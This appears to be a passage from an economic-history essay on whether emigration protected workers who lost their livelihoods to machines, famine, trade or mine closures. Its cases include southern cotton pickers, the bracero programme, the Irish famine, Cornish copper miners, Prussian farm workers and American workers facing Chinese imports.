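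The first and third columns are more believable, because a grower with more cotton in the field surely needs more hands, but their estimates are imprecise. The negative figure in the third column implies that better factory pay kept people in the cotton fields, which makes no sense. It probably arises because yields and pay outside farming rose together, so the regression could not separate their effects. The evidence that machines mattered is stronger than the evidence that wages elsewhere hardly did.

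One of the missing causes was the Soil Bank, a government programme that paid farmers to take land out of crops such as cotton. It ran from 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964. In 1958 farmers withdrew 4.9 million acres, or 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier. Grove and Heinicke estimate that, with other causes held constant, hand-picking fell about one and a half times as fast in the Soil Bank years as it did on average over the whole period. The pickers who lost work received no compensation.

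The studies also cover different years. Peterson and Kislev's study period starts in 1930, long before anyone could buy a mechanical cotton picker, so they had to estimate early machine costs from the rates charged for harvesting wheat. During the Second World War, factories and the army took many workers from the cotton fields, and the real pay of hand pickers more than doubled, as expected when pull is stronger than push. The historian Gavin Wright called the 1940s a decade of pull and the 1950s a decade of push, which is probably the best way to reconcile the estimates.

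In the 1940s, then, the safety valve worked much as its advocates had hoped. People left for better jobs, and pickers who stayed earned more. In the 1950s people kept leaving, but the pay of those who stayed fell. The departures may still have kept pay from falling further, but their effect was too small to offset that of the machines and the Soil Bank.

### Workers who lost the harvest and stayed

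Grove and Heinicke point out that displaced cotton pickers in the South may have stayed where they were, gone to small towns or moved away only years later. Their data cover cotton, not people, so they cannot say how many did each. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of the migration out of the South in the 1950s to the mechanical picker alone.

Those who left tended to be those with the best earning prospects elsewhere. Decades later, the old cotton belt still had some of the deepest rural poverty in the country, and Grove and Heinicke think displaced workers who never moved may be part of the reason. Williamson similarly observed that the poorest Europeans did not cross the Atlantic. Southern workers could leave without crossing an ocean or a national border, which suggests that money and legal barriers were only some of the obstacles. Southern states had also provided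 worse schools for Black children than for white children, which limited the jobs Black workers could get elsewhere.

It is harder to say how much leaving helped the pickers who went. Northern wages were higher than southern ones throughout the period, so those who found steady work probably gained. But migrants seldom went straight from a farm to a factory, and many arrived in cities where segregation was getting worse. The estimates of push and pull do not follow individual pickers before and after they moved, as Ferrie did for men going west in the 1850s, so they cannot show how much the pickers gained.

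Public money mainly supported mechanization. Federal and state governments paid for much of the research that made machine harvesting possible, including work on plants, weedkillers and cotton gins. Proposals to help displaced farm workers retrain or relocate failed. Leaving was therefore almost the only remedy available, and the workers least able to leave received no help.

### When people leave first and the machines follow

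The example of South Carolina's growers, who had pickers they did not use, suggests that workers can leave before farms mechanize, the reverse of the order in most accounts of displacement. Testing this is difficult because it requires finding departures that had nothing to do with machines, so that any machines that appear afterwards must be a response.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 came close to providing this. The river broke its levees in 145 places and covered 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross opened refugee camps, many of which white planters controlled. Guards beat Black workers who tried to leave, and camp officials withheld food from people who refused to work. The *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, published accounts of the abuse alongside notices of jobs in northern cities. Many families who had already lost their homes did not return.

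*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares counties flooded in 1927 with others in the same states, using 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. Before the flood, the Black share of the population had been changing at about the same rate in both groups. By 1930 it had fallen by 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover in the following decades. Among people found in both the 1920 and 1930 censuses, Black residents of flooded counties were 18 percentage points more likely to have left their state than Black residents of other counties. White residents of flooded counties were not significantly more likely to leave.

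Planters in the flooded counties turned to machinery. By 1940 the value of farm equipment was about 80 per cent higher than if it had followed the trend in counties that stayed dry. Allowing for soil, terrain and distance from the river reduces the difference to about 46 per cent. The number of tractors rose, and farms grew larger. These changes began well before the mechanical picker was on the market, so the first machines were for ploughing and planting.

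Flooded and unflooded counties had similar amounts of farm equipment in 1930 and diverged later. If the gap had arisen because farmers replaced equipment destroyed by the flood with better models, it should have opened at once and then closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own worn-out equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu also found no comparable loss of Black population or rise in farm capital in counties near other southern rivers that had not flooded.

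The population of the flooded counties did not fall noticeably, because white people moved in as Black people left. This is another version of Malthus's vacuum. Planters mechanised even though newcomers replaced many of those who had left, so the newcomers evidently cost more to employ.

Planters had tried hard to prevent the departures, apparently because they profited from low wages. Land values in the flooded counties did not jump after 1927, which suggests that buyers did not expect mechanised farming to be more profitable than the old system. Planters adopted machines when they could no longer get enough workers at those low wages. The workers who stayed should have gained some bargaining power, but there are no county wage records to show whether they did.

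### Half a million workers sent home

A change in American immigration policy provides the wage data that the flood lacks. From 1942 to 1964, agreements with Mexico let American farmers hire Mexican men, called braceros, on temporary contracts. By the late 1950s nearly half a million came each year. President Kennedy said that the programme was plainly harming the pay and employment of domestic farm workers, and the government ended it on the last day of 1964. The braceros had not chosen to leave, but for the American farm workers who remained, the effect on competition was the same as if half a million rivals had emigrated.

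*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses government archives to count the braceros in each state. In 1955, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in six states, including California and Texas, while other states employed few or none. If fewer workers meant higher pay, wages should have risen fastest after 1964 in the states that had relied on braceros most.

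They calculated beforehand how much farm wages should rise, in the same way as the models of Atlantic emigration. In a state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the workforce, wages would rise by about 12 per cent if growers changed nothing else. The rise would be about 3 per cent if growers could adjust how much equipment they used but not their methods or crops. If they could change those too, wages might not rise at all.

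Wages in the states that lost the most braceros rose no faster than wages elsewhere. The estimates are precise enough to rule out the 12 per cent rise and, with a little less confidence, the 3 per cent rise. Farmers also did not hire more domestic workers to replace the braceros. Clemens and colleagues found little sign that Mexicans without papers took their places in the short run. More than 99 per cent of the last braceros had registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years.

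After the bracero programme ended, growers bought machines or changed what they grew. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled output per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers had wanted it. They adopted it quickly once the braceros were gone. Growers in Ohio, where the end of the programme had no effect on the tomato harvest, did not adopt it quickly. Lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and several other crops had no comparable machine, and production of most of these fell in the states that had depended on braceros.

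To explain why pay did not rise at all, Clemens and colleagues offer a model in which farmers can choose between hand labour and machines. In an invented example, a district has 1,000 acres and 60 workers. Each 100 acres needs ten workers by hand or two with a machine, and the machine costs $2,400 a season more than the hand tools. The machine replaces eight workers, so it saves money when a worker costs more than $300 a season. If pay rose above $300, every farmer would want a machine and most workers would be idle. If pay fell below $300, every farmer would go back to hand labour and there would be too few workers. Pay therefore stays at $300, with half of the land farmed by each method.

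If 20 workers now leave, farmers switch another 250 acres to machines, and the remaining 40 workers are exactly enough to farm the land this way. Each acre farmed by hand still has as many workers as before, so a worker there is worth no more to the farmer, and pay stays at $300. Pay would begin to rise only if fewer than 20 workers remained, when machines would already be farming all the land. In the Atlantic formula, the elasticity of substitution between these limits is infinite.

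In this model, the cost of the machine sets the wage. If the extra cost of a machine fell to $1,600, pay would drop to $200, no matter how many people had emigrated. Cotton harvesting followed a similar pattern. Between 1949 and 1964, the cost of machine harvesting in the Delta states fell from 9.4 to 5.6 cents a pound, and the cost of hand-picking fell from 11.8 to 7.7 cents. Hand-picking remained somewhat more expensive throughout, so the match is not exact, but the model helps explain how pickers' pay could fall while so many of them were leaving.

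The bracero result depends on a usable machine already being available. Where none exists, the model predicts that growers who lose workers will both raise wages and cut production until the crop is no longer profitable. Even without a machine, the gain to workers who stay is limited, because growers who stop planting strawberries also stop hiring people to pick them.

### Who gets the benefit of the machines?

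Mechanisation can make the workers who remain more productive even when it holds down their pay. By 1940, the value of crops per resident was about 45 per cent higher in the flooded counties than in comparable dry ones, and the gap kept growing for at least two more decades. Some of this gain came from clearing new land. The rest was apparently not a windfall for the planters, since land prices did not jump, and much of it probably went to pay for the equipment.

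When workers leave, people may be encouraged to invent new machines as well as buy existing ones. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz study this question through emigration and patents in Sweden. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang 2024) lists their work among studies that trace a change in the direction of technology to out-migration. Invention could hurt the workers who stay by making the machines that compete with them cheaper, but it could also create new work for them in other trades. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was too small to have prompted new inventions, so their result concerns only the adoption of existing machines.

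Yang looked for gains outside farming by studying migration from the South between 1940 and 1970. Some southern counties had sent earlier migrants to northern places that later attracted many newcomers, and others to places that attracted few. These connections drew more people away from the first group of counties for reasons that had little to do with conditions in the South. Those counties ended up with fewer farm workers and more tractors, but the migration had relatively little effect on farm output.

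Counties with stronger links to the growing parts of the North also gained factories. Yang reports that between 1970 and 2010, counties with distinctly stronger links than average (by one standard deviation) had 8 per cent more manufacturing jobs, 14 per cent more capital spending by manufacturers and a 15 per cent larger manufacturing payroll. Since payroll rose by more than employment, pay per worker probably rose too. Education levels did not improve in the same way, so better schooling does not explain the gain.

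Comparing counties cannot show whether the South as a whole gained or factories merely located in one county instead of another. Yang therefore built a model of the entire American economy and simulated it without migration from South to North. In the model, migration had raised consumption per person in the South by 3.2 per cent by 1970 and lowered it in the North by 0.4 per cent. About 70 per cent of the overall welfare gain came from employers' ability to replace labour with capital, so machines were the South's main way of adjusting to losing workers, even though they also limited farm workers' pay.

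Workers who stay can therefore gain when others leave, even if machines replace those who left, but they may have to change trades. Any wage gain in the old trade comes soon after people leave. The factory jobs took decades to build up, and many went to people who had never picked cotton. A man who lost his harvest job at 40 in 1955 was 55 by 1970, when the period of Yang's main results begins.

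## Did emigration save people from famine?

When potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, labourers lost both their food and their pay. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and roughly as many emigrated. Emigration saved many lives, but the people most likely to die were the least able to leave.

### A crop that did not come back

The blight destroyed about a third of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. It did less damage in 1847, but farmers had few seed potatoes to plant, and in 1848 it ruined most of the harvest again. Growers had no reliable defence until the 1890s, according to Ó Gráda in *Ireland's Great Famine*. Before the blight, about a third of Ireland's 8.5 million people ate almost nothing but potatoes, and a man ate four to five kilos a day. Potatoes were the cheapest food available, so these people had no cheaper food to turn to when the crop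 failed.

Irish farmers also employed more than a million labourers and paid most of them largely in potatoes. They could not switch to grain, because the same land would not have grown enough of it. Ó Gráda (2018), in *The Next World and the New World*, therefore treats the blight as a lasting ecological loss, unlike the single bad harvest behind most famines. In the two-region diagram, the blight permanently lowered the Irish demand curve for labour, so the old wage could return only if deaths or permanent departures shrank the workforce.

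Relief after an ordinary crop failure has to keep people alive until the next harvest. The British government first gave the Irish poor jobs on public works, which employed 700,000 people in the spring of 1847. It then opened soup kitchens that fed about three million people a day at their peak. Deaths fell sharply that summer, though the season also helped. Officials closed most of the kitchens in August, expecting a good harvest, and left Irish ratepayers to fund relief, mainly through workhouses. Two years later, nearly 900,000 people still depended on relief. More generous relief would have saved many of those who died, but it would have had to continue for years unless people emigrated or found another way to live.

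### Who got away

Irish arrivals at the main American ports rose from 57,000 in 1846 to 218,000 in 1851 and fell back to 56,000 in 1855, according to figures compiled by Anbinder and McCaffrey (2015) in *Which Irish men and women immigrated to the United States*. More than 300,000 people moved from Ireland to Britain between 1841 and 1851. The number of deaths is less certain because Ireland did not yet register them.

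Ó Gráda and O'Rourke (1997), in *Migration as disaster relief*, conclude that emigration undoubtedly saved many lives by bringing famine victims to food overseas. The number is much harder to estimate. About one in eight of the population died, so if a million emigrants had stayed and faced that average risk, about 125,000 of them would have died. Most emigrants were not among the very poorest, so their risk was probably lower, and some died on the voyage or at Grosse-Isle, the quarantine station near Quebec. But their leaving also helped others survive, because it left more food and relief for those who stayed.

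The fare from Liverpool to America was about £4, and the journey cost a farm labourer more than half a year's wages. A couple with three children, all paying full fare, would have needed more than two and a half years' wages. This is a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to pay for the move that would make them less poor. Famine makes the trap worse because it increases the gain from leaving while using up the savings that would pay for the ticket. The destitute stayed behind, but in 1849 the parish priest of Kenmare, in County Kerry, wrote that the better-off were "flying to America as if they were running from a plague".

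Ó Gráda and O'Rourke compared counties and found that the richer ones had more emigrants per death. We would expect this if the poorest could not afford to leave, but the ratio is also high partly because few people died in the richer counties. The county figures are also weak. Anbinder and McCaffrey list Ó Gráda and O'Rourke among the many scholars who relied on estimates by the geographer S. H. Cousens. He subtracted reported famine deaths from each county's fall in population and assumed that the rest had emigrated, so he counted unreported deaths as emigration.

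Anbinder and McCaffrey found passenger lists for 69 ships that reached New York between 1846 and 1854 showing the county where each Irish passenger was born. The lists cover 18,000 people, or 2 per cent of the Irish who landed there. Cavan, in the northern midlands, and Mayo, in the far west, lost similar shares of their populations between 1841 and 1851, at 28 and 29 per cent. But the number who had sailed to New York by 1854 equalled a fifth of Cavan's pre-famine population and only 7 per cent of Mayo's. Some people from Mayo went to Britain or to other American ports, but the difference is large enough to suggest that death accounted for much more of Mayo's loss than of Cavan's.

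But emigration did not simply rise with income. Only 5 per cent of the people of Down, a fairly prosperous county near Belfast, sailed to New York. They had less reason to leave, and many emigrants from that part of Ireland preferred Philadelphia. Cavan was neither among the richest counties nor among the very poorest, and thousands of its people were used to going to England for seasonal work. Anbinder and McCaffrey suggest that the famine hurt Cavan's people enough to make them want to leave but left them still able to go.

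Britain was closer and cheaper to reach. Ireland was then part of the United Kingdom, so moving there was legally a move within one country. Those who settled in British towns were among the poorest who managed to leave Ireland. But British local authorities paid for poor relief from local taxes and, except in cases of illness, reserved it for people with a legal claim to live there. A law of June 1847 made it easier to send paupers without such a claim home, and the authorities returned about 67,500 paupers to Ireland between 1847 and 1853. Nobody knows how many more people stayed in Ireland because they feared being sent back. Irish towns offered even less of an escape, since blight had struck the whole island. The number of people born in Mayo who lived elsewhere in Ireland rose by only 1,550 between 1841 and 1851.

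### When someone else paid

The third Marquess of Lansdowne owned a large estate around Kenmare but did not live there. By April 1851 the Kenmare workhouse was supporting more than 3,300 people, many of them in rented buildings. Lansdowne's agent, William Steuart Trench, wrote that the inmates had plenty of food but were dying of fever, dysentery and scurvy. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, he estimated that passage to North America would cost £5 a head, less than keeping someone in the workhouse for a year. Lansdowne agreed to pay. *Assisted Emigration*, a local history, reports that he sent more than 3,900 tenants between 1851 and 1855.

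Most of them arrived in New York penniless and unable to read, and many spoke only Irish. They crowded into the Five Points slum. On one street there, three fifths of the families from the estate opened accounts at a savings bank for Irish immigrants. The median first deposit by people from the Kenmare area was $99, about three months' wages, compared with $60 for the bank's Irish customers overall. Ó Gráda could trace only 47 of the men from their bank records to the 1860 census. The share of them working as labourers had fallen from 79 to 70 per cent, mainly because more had become pedlars or small traders.

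The emigrants who saved money were doing better than many others from the estate. In 1852 the Boston authorities sent a large number who were destitute back to New York, where they had landed. Most of the tenants sailed after the worst of the famine was over. The scheme is therefore better evidence that very poor people could support themselves abroad than that paying their fares saved their lives.

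The other scheme was official. Between October 1848 and July 1850, the colonial secretary, Earl Grey, sent more than 4,000 orphan girls from Irish workhouses to Australia, where men aged 21 to 45 outnumbered women of that age by almost two to one. Most of the girls were between 16 and 19, and they began as servants under contract. Historians have traced nearly a third of them. Most of these married within a few years, and on average they lived to 62. Women who had no children are harder to trace, so the group as a whole may have fared less well. In Sydney, the courts cancelled about one contract in nine. The colonists complained about having to pay for the scheme, about the girls' lack of skills and, in many cases, about their Catholicism, and the scheme ended after less than two years.

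The British government helped few people emigrate. It paid for 366 people to go to New York from Ballykilcline, a Crown estate in County Roscommon, at £6.70 each, according to timeline.ie's *Assisted Emigration from Ireland*. Six families refused the offer, and the Crown evicted them. In 1849 a new law let local poor law boards borrow to send workhouse inmates abroad, and by March 1851 they had sent 2,592 people at £4.30 each. These schemes cost far less per head than the £22 the government had spent on settlers in Upper Canada in 1823. But the boards in the worst-hit western counties were already short of money, and most of the inmates sent abroad came from elsewhere. Landlords helped at least 22,000 people leave between 1846 and 1850. Many other landlords were deep in debt, and none in Donegal, Mayo or Connemara ran a large scheme.

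In March 1847 a group of Irish landlords and politicians asked the prime minister to help 1.5 million people move to Canada over three years. Ministers refused such requests, and Charles Wood, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, was firmly against paying. They argued that public money would replace what relatives and landlords were already paying and would drive up fares. They also expected people to enter workhouses just to qualify for a ticket, and feared sending the colonies the sick and the idle.

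Fares did not rise as feared. Immigration from the United Kingdom to the United States more than doubled between 1847 and 1851, yet the usual fare fell slightly because shipowners found more and larger ships. Ministers had more reason to worry that state aid would replace private money, since relatives did pay for many emigrants to travel. But that concern did not apply to a labourer in Mayo who had no relatives abroad to pay his fare.

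Ó Gráda estimates that half of the £4.5 million spent on public works in 1846–47 could have paid for 200,000 people to emigrate. That allows more than £11 a head, over twice what Trench expected to spend, so the estimate does not depend on cheap tickets. In the worst western counties about a quarter of the population died. If the 200,000 had come from there, emigration might have saved some 50,000 lives, twice as many as if they had faced the average Irish death rate. This does not account for deaths on the crossing, or for people who lived on wages from the public works and would have needed food until they could sail. Ó Gráda thinks the United States would have let the extra emigrants in, although hostility to the Irish was already strong.

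### How emigrants paid for one another

Relatives who had already emigrated did much of what the government would not, sending money home (remittances) or buying tickets in New York for people still in Ireland. James Garvin, from Castletownroche in County Cork, joined his sister Ellen in New York in 1852 and lived with her at first. Ellen had arrived in 1845, and their brothers John and William in 1850. Historians call this pattern of relatives following one another chain migration.

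Chain migration let people escape the poverty trap because relatives in America could pay the fare out of their wages there. If $99 was three months' pay in New York, a £4 ticket (about $20) cost an immigrant there less than three weeks' pay. The same ticket cost a labourer in Ireland more than half a year's pay.

In 1850 *The Illustrated London News* reported that nearly £1 million a year was coming from America through Liverpool firms to help poor people in Ireland emigrate, not counting passages bought in New York. At £4 each, that would have paid for about 250,000 tickets, far more than the 158,000 Irish people who reached the main American ports that year. Either the newspaper's figure was too high or much of the money went on food and rent. Even so, family money could plausibly have paid for most of the crossings.

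At first this help went mainly to places that already had emigrants. Parishes whose people had begun leaving before the famine later supplied the New York savings bank with three times as many customers as other parishes. But each new emigrant from a poor district could help others follow, and in time the pattern reversed. *The long-run impact of historical shocks on the decision to migrate* (Narciso, Severgnini and Vardanyan, 2020) linked the Irish censuses of 1901 and 1911 to the records of Ellis Island, the main American immigration station. It found that people born in the counties where the famine had been worst were more likely to emigrate, even 50 to 70 years later.

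Narciso and colleagues still found this effect after allowing for the number of famine emigrants from each county, so family networks may not be the whole explanation. But they had to infer those numbers from surnames and could match only about a fifth of the migrants. The worst-hit counties had also been the poorest before the famine, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the famine from those of earlier poverty.

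Ireland's population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851. Most countries regain their population after a famine because the fields recover and survivors have more children. In Ireland the old potato economy was gone, and survivors who might have rebuilt the population could now get to America more easily. Library Ireland's *1861 Census* records that another 1.16 million people emigrated in the ten years after 1851, while the population fell by 788,000. Births therefore exceeded deaths by only enough to replace about a third of those who left. The vacuum Malthus described filled only briefly, in a few remote western districts. Irish wages rose in the following decades, but people kept leaving, and the island still has fewer inhabitants than in 1841, according to the Economics Observatory.

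### Finland, where few went overseas

Finland had a famine of similar severity twenty years later, but hardly anyone crossed the Atlantic to escape it. The grain harvest failed in 1867 after several poor years, and rural incomes collapsed. *Poverty, Inequality and the Finnish 1860s Famine* (Voutilainen, 2016) argues that land laws had left a growing number of labourers without land or steady work, so they had little protection when the harvest failed. Nearly a tenth of the population died. Some Finns moved to other parts of the Russian Empire, which then included Finland, but Newby found in *Neither Do These Tenants Or Their Children Emigrate!* (2014) that "American Fever" did not arrive until two decades later.

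Extreme hunger alone, then, does not produce mass emigration overseas. Finns were even poorer than the Irish, and few probably had relatives in America who could send them tickets. But the comparison cannot show how many lives emigration saved in Ireland. Ireland lost a slightly larger share of its people to famine even with mass emigration, but its main food crop failed repeatedly, while Finnish farmers could sow grain again in the same fields. Unlike Ireland, Finland also ran its own finances and relief, although Newby notes in *The Enormous Failure of Nature* that its leaders shared the British fear that free aid would demoralise the poor.

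The cost of moving keeps the people in greatest need from emigrating unless someone else pays, and this is still true today. In 2015, remittances equalled 1.8 per cent of national income in the median country with income below $500 a head, but 6.7 per cent where income was between $2,000 and $5,000. Ó Gráda reads this as a sign that the poorest people still cannot afford to go abroad. Relatives who have already left can also help by sending money for food instead of tickets. During the Somali famine of 2011–12, families with relatives in Europe or the United States could often stay in their villages, while many without such help ended up in refugee camps in Kenya and Ethiopia.

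## When trade or industrial decline destroyed livelihoods, did people move?

Workers who lose their jobs to cheap imports or mine closures seldom face a threat to their lives, so they have more time than famine victims to decide whether to leave. Many people left the grain-growing counties of Prussia before the First World War and the copper-mining parishes of Cornwall after 1866. But in the United States after 2000, workers became less likely to move away from places where Chinese competition was destroying factory jobs.

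### American grain in Prussia

In the late nineteenth century, railways opened the interior of North and South America to farming, and steamships made it cheap to send the harvest to Europe. German farm imports from the United States and Argentina rose from almost nothing in the early 1880s to more than 400 million marks a year. In *Trade Shocks, Labour Markets and Migration in the First Globalisation*, Bräuer and Kersting (2024) studied how this "grain invasion" affected Prussia, the largest German state. The employment rate and total income fell in the counties that faced the most competition, but income per head did not. Bräuer and Kersting attribute the difference to migration. Most of the movers went to other parts of Prussia, so this is evidence of how the safety valve works when workers don't have to cross a border.

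An earlier version of the study, by Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021), in *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization*, sets out the method and gives detailed results. Nobody recorded how much competition each county faced, so they estimated it from the crops that local farmers grew:

exposure = Σ (rise in net imports of a crop ÷ total area under the crop) × county's area under the crop ÷ workers in the county

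The Σ means the calculation adds up all the crops. In an invented example, annual wheat imports rise by 100 million marks and farmers grow wheat on 2 million hectares, which makes 50 marks of new competition per hectare. A county with 6,000 hectares of wheat and 20,000 workers then has an exposure of 15 marks per worker. The average wage at the time was about 635 marks a year. Two counties that depended equally on farming could have very different exposure, because imports of wheat, fodder and oilseeds rose much more than imports of rye.

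German imports might also have risen because German farming was declining for other reasons. To account for this, Bräuer and colleagues used Italy's imports from the same two countries as an instrument, since a bad harvest in Prussia should not change what Italians bought from Argentina.

In a county with 15 marks more exposure per worker, employment grew about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly. Employment in the average county was growing by 2 per cent a year, so most exposed counties were still adding jobs, but more slowly than the others. Total income from work grew about 0.35 points a year more slowly. Income per head grew only 0.05 points more slowly, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

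The size of the migration response is less clear. Bräuer and colleagues put the extra net loss at roughly 0.1 per cent of the population a year, but the coefficient they report implies nearly 0.2 per cent. Even the larger figure accounts for less than half of the lost employment growth. Both figures are net, so some of the loss may reflect fewer people moving in rather than more residents leaving.

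The income figures also have a weakness, because tax records gave incomes only by district, and each of Prussia's 37 districts contained many counties. The researchers divided each district's income among its counties according to their urban and rural populations. A badly hit farming county therefore gets the same rural income per head as an unaffected neighbour in the same district, which would hide part of any fall. Wages of rural day labourers, which do not depend on this assumption, show no fall between 1892 and 1901 either. People who stayed therefore probably did not become much poorer, but the evidence that migration protected them is indirect.

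There is better evidence about where migrants found work. In Brandenburg, the province around Berlin, more than 30 per cent of all workers came from other Prussian provinces. Migrants to the industrial provinces were on average less skilled than the locals and often took heavy, badly paid jobs. They made up the largest share of workers in chemicals and machinery, where Germany was becoming more competitive abroad. A farmhand could learn such a job quickly. Bräuer and Kersting's *Labour Mobility Mitigating Trade Shocks* reports that displaced workers went mainly to cities that already had migrants from their home counties, much as Irish emigrants followed their relatives to New York. Some of the farms they left switched to livestock, which faced less foreign competition.

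### Copper miners after 1866

In the 1850s Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, produced more than 80 per cent of Britain's copper and nearly a quarter of the world's recorded copper ore, according to the University of Exeter's *Decennial Migration*. The American Civil War pushed up the price of copper, and mines in many countries expanded. When the war ended, the price crashed, and Cornish copper mining never recovered. Evans and Saunders (2015) explain in *A World of Copper* that the price stayed low because of new mines near Lake Superior in Michigan. Copper there occurs naturally as metal, so producers could melt it without the long smelting process that Cornish ore needed.

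In August 1866 *The Spectator* summarised a letter reporting that 78 Cornish mines were being forced to close and that the people must "either emigrate or starve". The magazine hoped this was an exaggeration, but pay was falling. A hard-working miner near St Just earned about £3 3s a month in 1865 and £2 10s in 1867, according to Cornwall Online's *What do they know of Cornwall, who only Cornwall know?*. Over the same period the price of a sack of flour rose from £1 10s to £2 10s, so a month's pay bought one sack instead of two.

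About 43,500 more Cornish-born people left Cornwall than returned in the 1850s. The figure rose to 54,000 in the 1860s and to 73,000, nearly 19 per cent of the Cornish-born population, in the 1870s. *We don't travel much … only to South Africa* (Deacon, 2007) gives these figures and separates people who went directly overseas from those who first moved to England or Wales. The last column of the table counts people who had already left Cornwall, so adding it to the other columns would count them twice.

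| Net migration of Cornish-born people | From Cornwall to England and Wales | From Cornwall directly overseas | From England and Wales to overseas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–71 | 26,200 | 27,800 | 10,300 |
| 1871–81 | 40,800 | 32,400 | 3,300 |
| 1881–91 | 18,100 | 18,900 | 11,100 |
| 1891–1901 | 24,000 | 13,000 | 1,800 |

Cornwall had been sending people abroad for decades, so the totals alone cannot show that the crash caused these departures. Differences between areas within Cornwall are better evidence. In the 1850s, areas with many miners lost fewer people than farming areas did. In the 1860s and 1870s, the areas with the most miners tended to lose the most people. The correlation between the share of men in mining and net departures rose from −0.34 in the 1850s to 0.59 in the 1870s. In the mining districts of Redruth, Truro and Liskeard, more than half of the men aged 15 to 24 left during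 the 1870s.

The United States was the most popular overseas destination for Cornish emigrants, and by the end of the century about half of those going there chose Michigan. Thomas Cook, from the mining parish of St Agnes, emigrated in 1868 and settled in Houghton, in the Michigan copper district. He married another Cornish emigrant and was still working as a miner when he died in 1907. In *St Agnes*, Deacon (2022) traced 13 men from the parish who were born around 1850 and still alive in 1891. Nine were in the United States and only two in Cornwall.

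Others went to South Australia, where new copper mines were opening on the Yorke Peninsula, and in the 1890s to the gold mines of the Transvaal in southern Africa. By the time the mines failed, Cornwall had a well-organised emigration business, and many people knew where to apply. Payton, in *Maritime history and the emigration trade*, describes how Cornish mine managers had recruited miners for Mexico and Virginia since the 1830s, while agents for the colonies put up posters and read out emigrants' letters at public meetings.

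In the 1870s the price of tin, Cornwall's other main metal, also fell, and many families who could not afford to go overseas went instead to the coalfields of Durham and South Wales, the iron mines of Cumberland and the textile mills of Lancashire. According to Deacon's *The Great Emigration*, they meant to move overseas later. The table suggests that many did, since 11,100 Cornish-born people moved overseas from elsewhere in England and Wales in the 1880s. Moving in two stages thus gave people with no relatives abroad to pay their fares another way out of the poverty trap. But Cornish migrants could also displace other workers. In December 1865 colliery owners at Cramlington, in Northumberland, brought in more than 400 Cornish men with their families to replace strikers, whom they evicted from their homes.

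### Where the demand for labour went

The Michigan mines were hiring Cornish miners while Michigan copper kept the Cornish mines from recovering. In the two-region diagram, the growth of Michigan mining lowered the demand curve for labour in Cornwall and raised it in Michigan, so the wage gap widened just when people most needed to leave. Cornish miners also had skills that were worth as much in Houghton as at home. Some had gone to Michigan as early as the 1840s and helped to open the district that later took business from the Cornish mines and hired the miners who lost their work.

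Displaced miners needed to move to a place that was gaining from the change, because other mining regions abroad were losing work too. The fall in copper prices also ended deep mining at Burra in South Australia in 1868 and closed a large British-owned copper mine in Cuba, and both places had once recruited Cornishmen. Even where mining was growing, the gains for migrants could end. According to Michigan Technological University's *An Interior Ellis Island*, Michigan's mines came to favour unskilled immigrants with no mining background as they introduced more machinery, and many Cornish miners moved on to Montana, Arizona, South America and Africa.

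In Prussia, the connection between the lost jobs and the new ones was looser. Demand for farm labour was rising on the American prairies that produced the grain, but most displaced Prussians went to German cities. German industry was growing for many reasons, and cheap grain was at most one of them. Still, the railways, steamships and open markets that brought in American wheat also helped German firms sell machinery abroad, so trade reduced demand for labour in some counties and increased it in places workers could reach by train.

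Chinese competition after 1990 also raised demand for labour, but mainly in Chinese factories, where pay was so far below American wages that no American furniture worker could gain by following the work. Displaced workers needed their own country's exports to grow instead, and that growth varied by country. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that job losses were especially large in the United States and Britain, whose exports to China did not grow much, and smaller in Germany and Switzerland, which greatly increased their exports to China.

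### Chinese imports and American workers

American imports from China rose from about $250 per worker in 1991 to more than $4,000 in 2015. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that the losses from this competition had stayed in the places that made the goods China now sold, and that the population of those places had hardly responded. Many economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the losses thinly across the country.

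Autor and colleagues (2025) use linked census and employment records to follow places and people separately from 2000 to 2019. They compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. By 2019, a zone with exposure one standard deviation above average had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 1.4 per cent of its original working-age population, or about one manufacturing job in seven. But it had also gained other jobs, mostly after 2010 and in fields such as health care, education, shops and restaurants. These gains equalled 3.5 per cent of the original population, more than twice the loss.

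Few of the new jobs went to people who had lost factory work. Most went to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. The population also grew, so the share of adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019, though the difference was no longer statistically significant.

People who worked in manufacturing in exposed zones in 2000 were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be working in another zone by 2019 than similar workers from less exposed zones. They were 2.5 points more likely to have a job outside manufacturing in the same zone, and these jobs often paid worse. The drop in moves was concentrated among low-paid workers. The study counts a move only when someone has a job in the new place, so it misses people who moved and did not find work.

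Exposed zones did lose some workers through moves within the country, but only because fewer people arrived. By 2019 the inflow of workers from other zones had fallen by about 0.6 per cent of the original working-age population, and the outflow had fallen by half as much. Fewer arrivals reduce competition for the workers who stay as much as departures would, but they do not help displaced workers who might have earned more elsewhere. In this case, immigrants and school leavers more than made up for the loss.

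### Why robots and imports had different effects

Industrial robots also destroyed American factory jobs in these years. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, compared the effects of robots and Chinese imports across 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. To isolate causes outside each zone, they measured its exposure by combining its 1990 mix of industries with the growth of robots and Chinese imports in other rich countries. Robots clearly reduced the working-age population, while imports did not. Here too, the population fell because fewer people moved in, about four fewer for each new robot, while robots caused few residents to leave.

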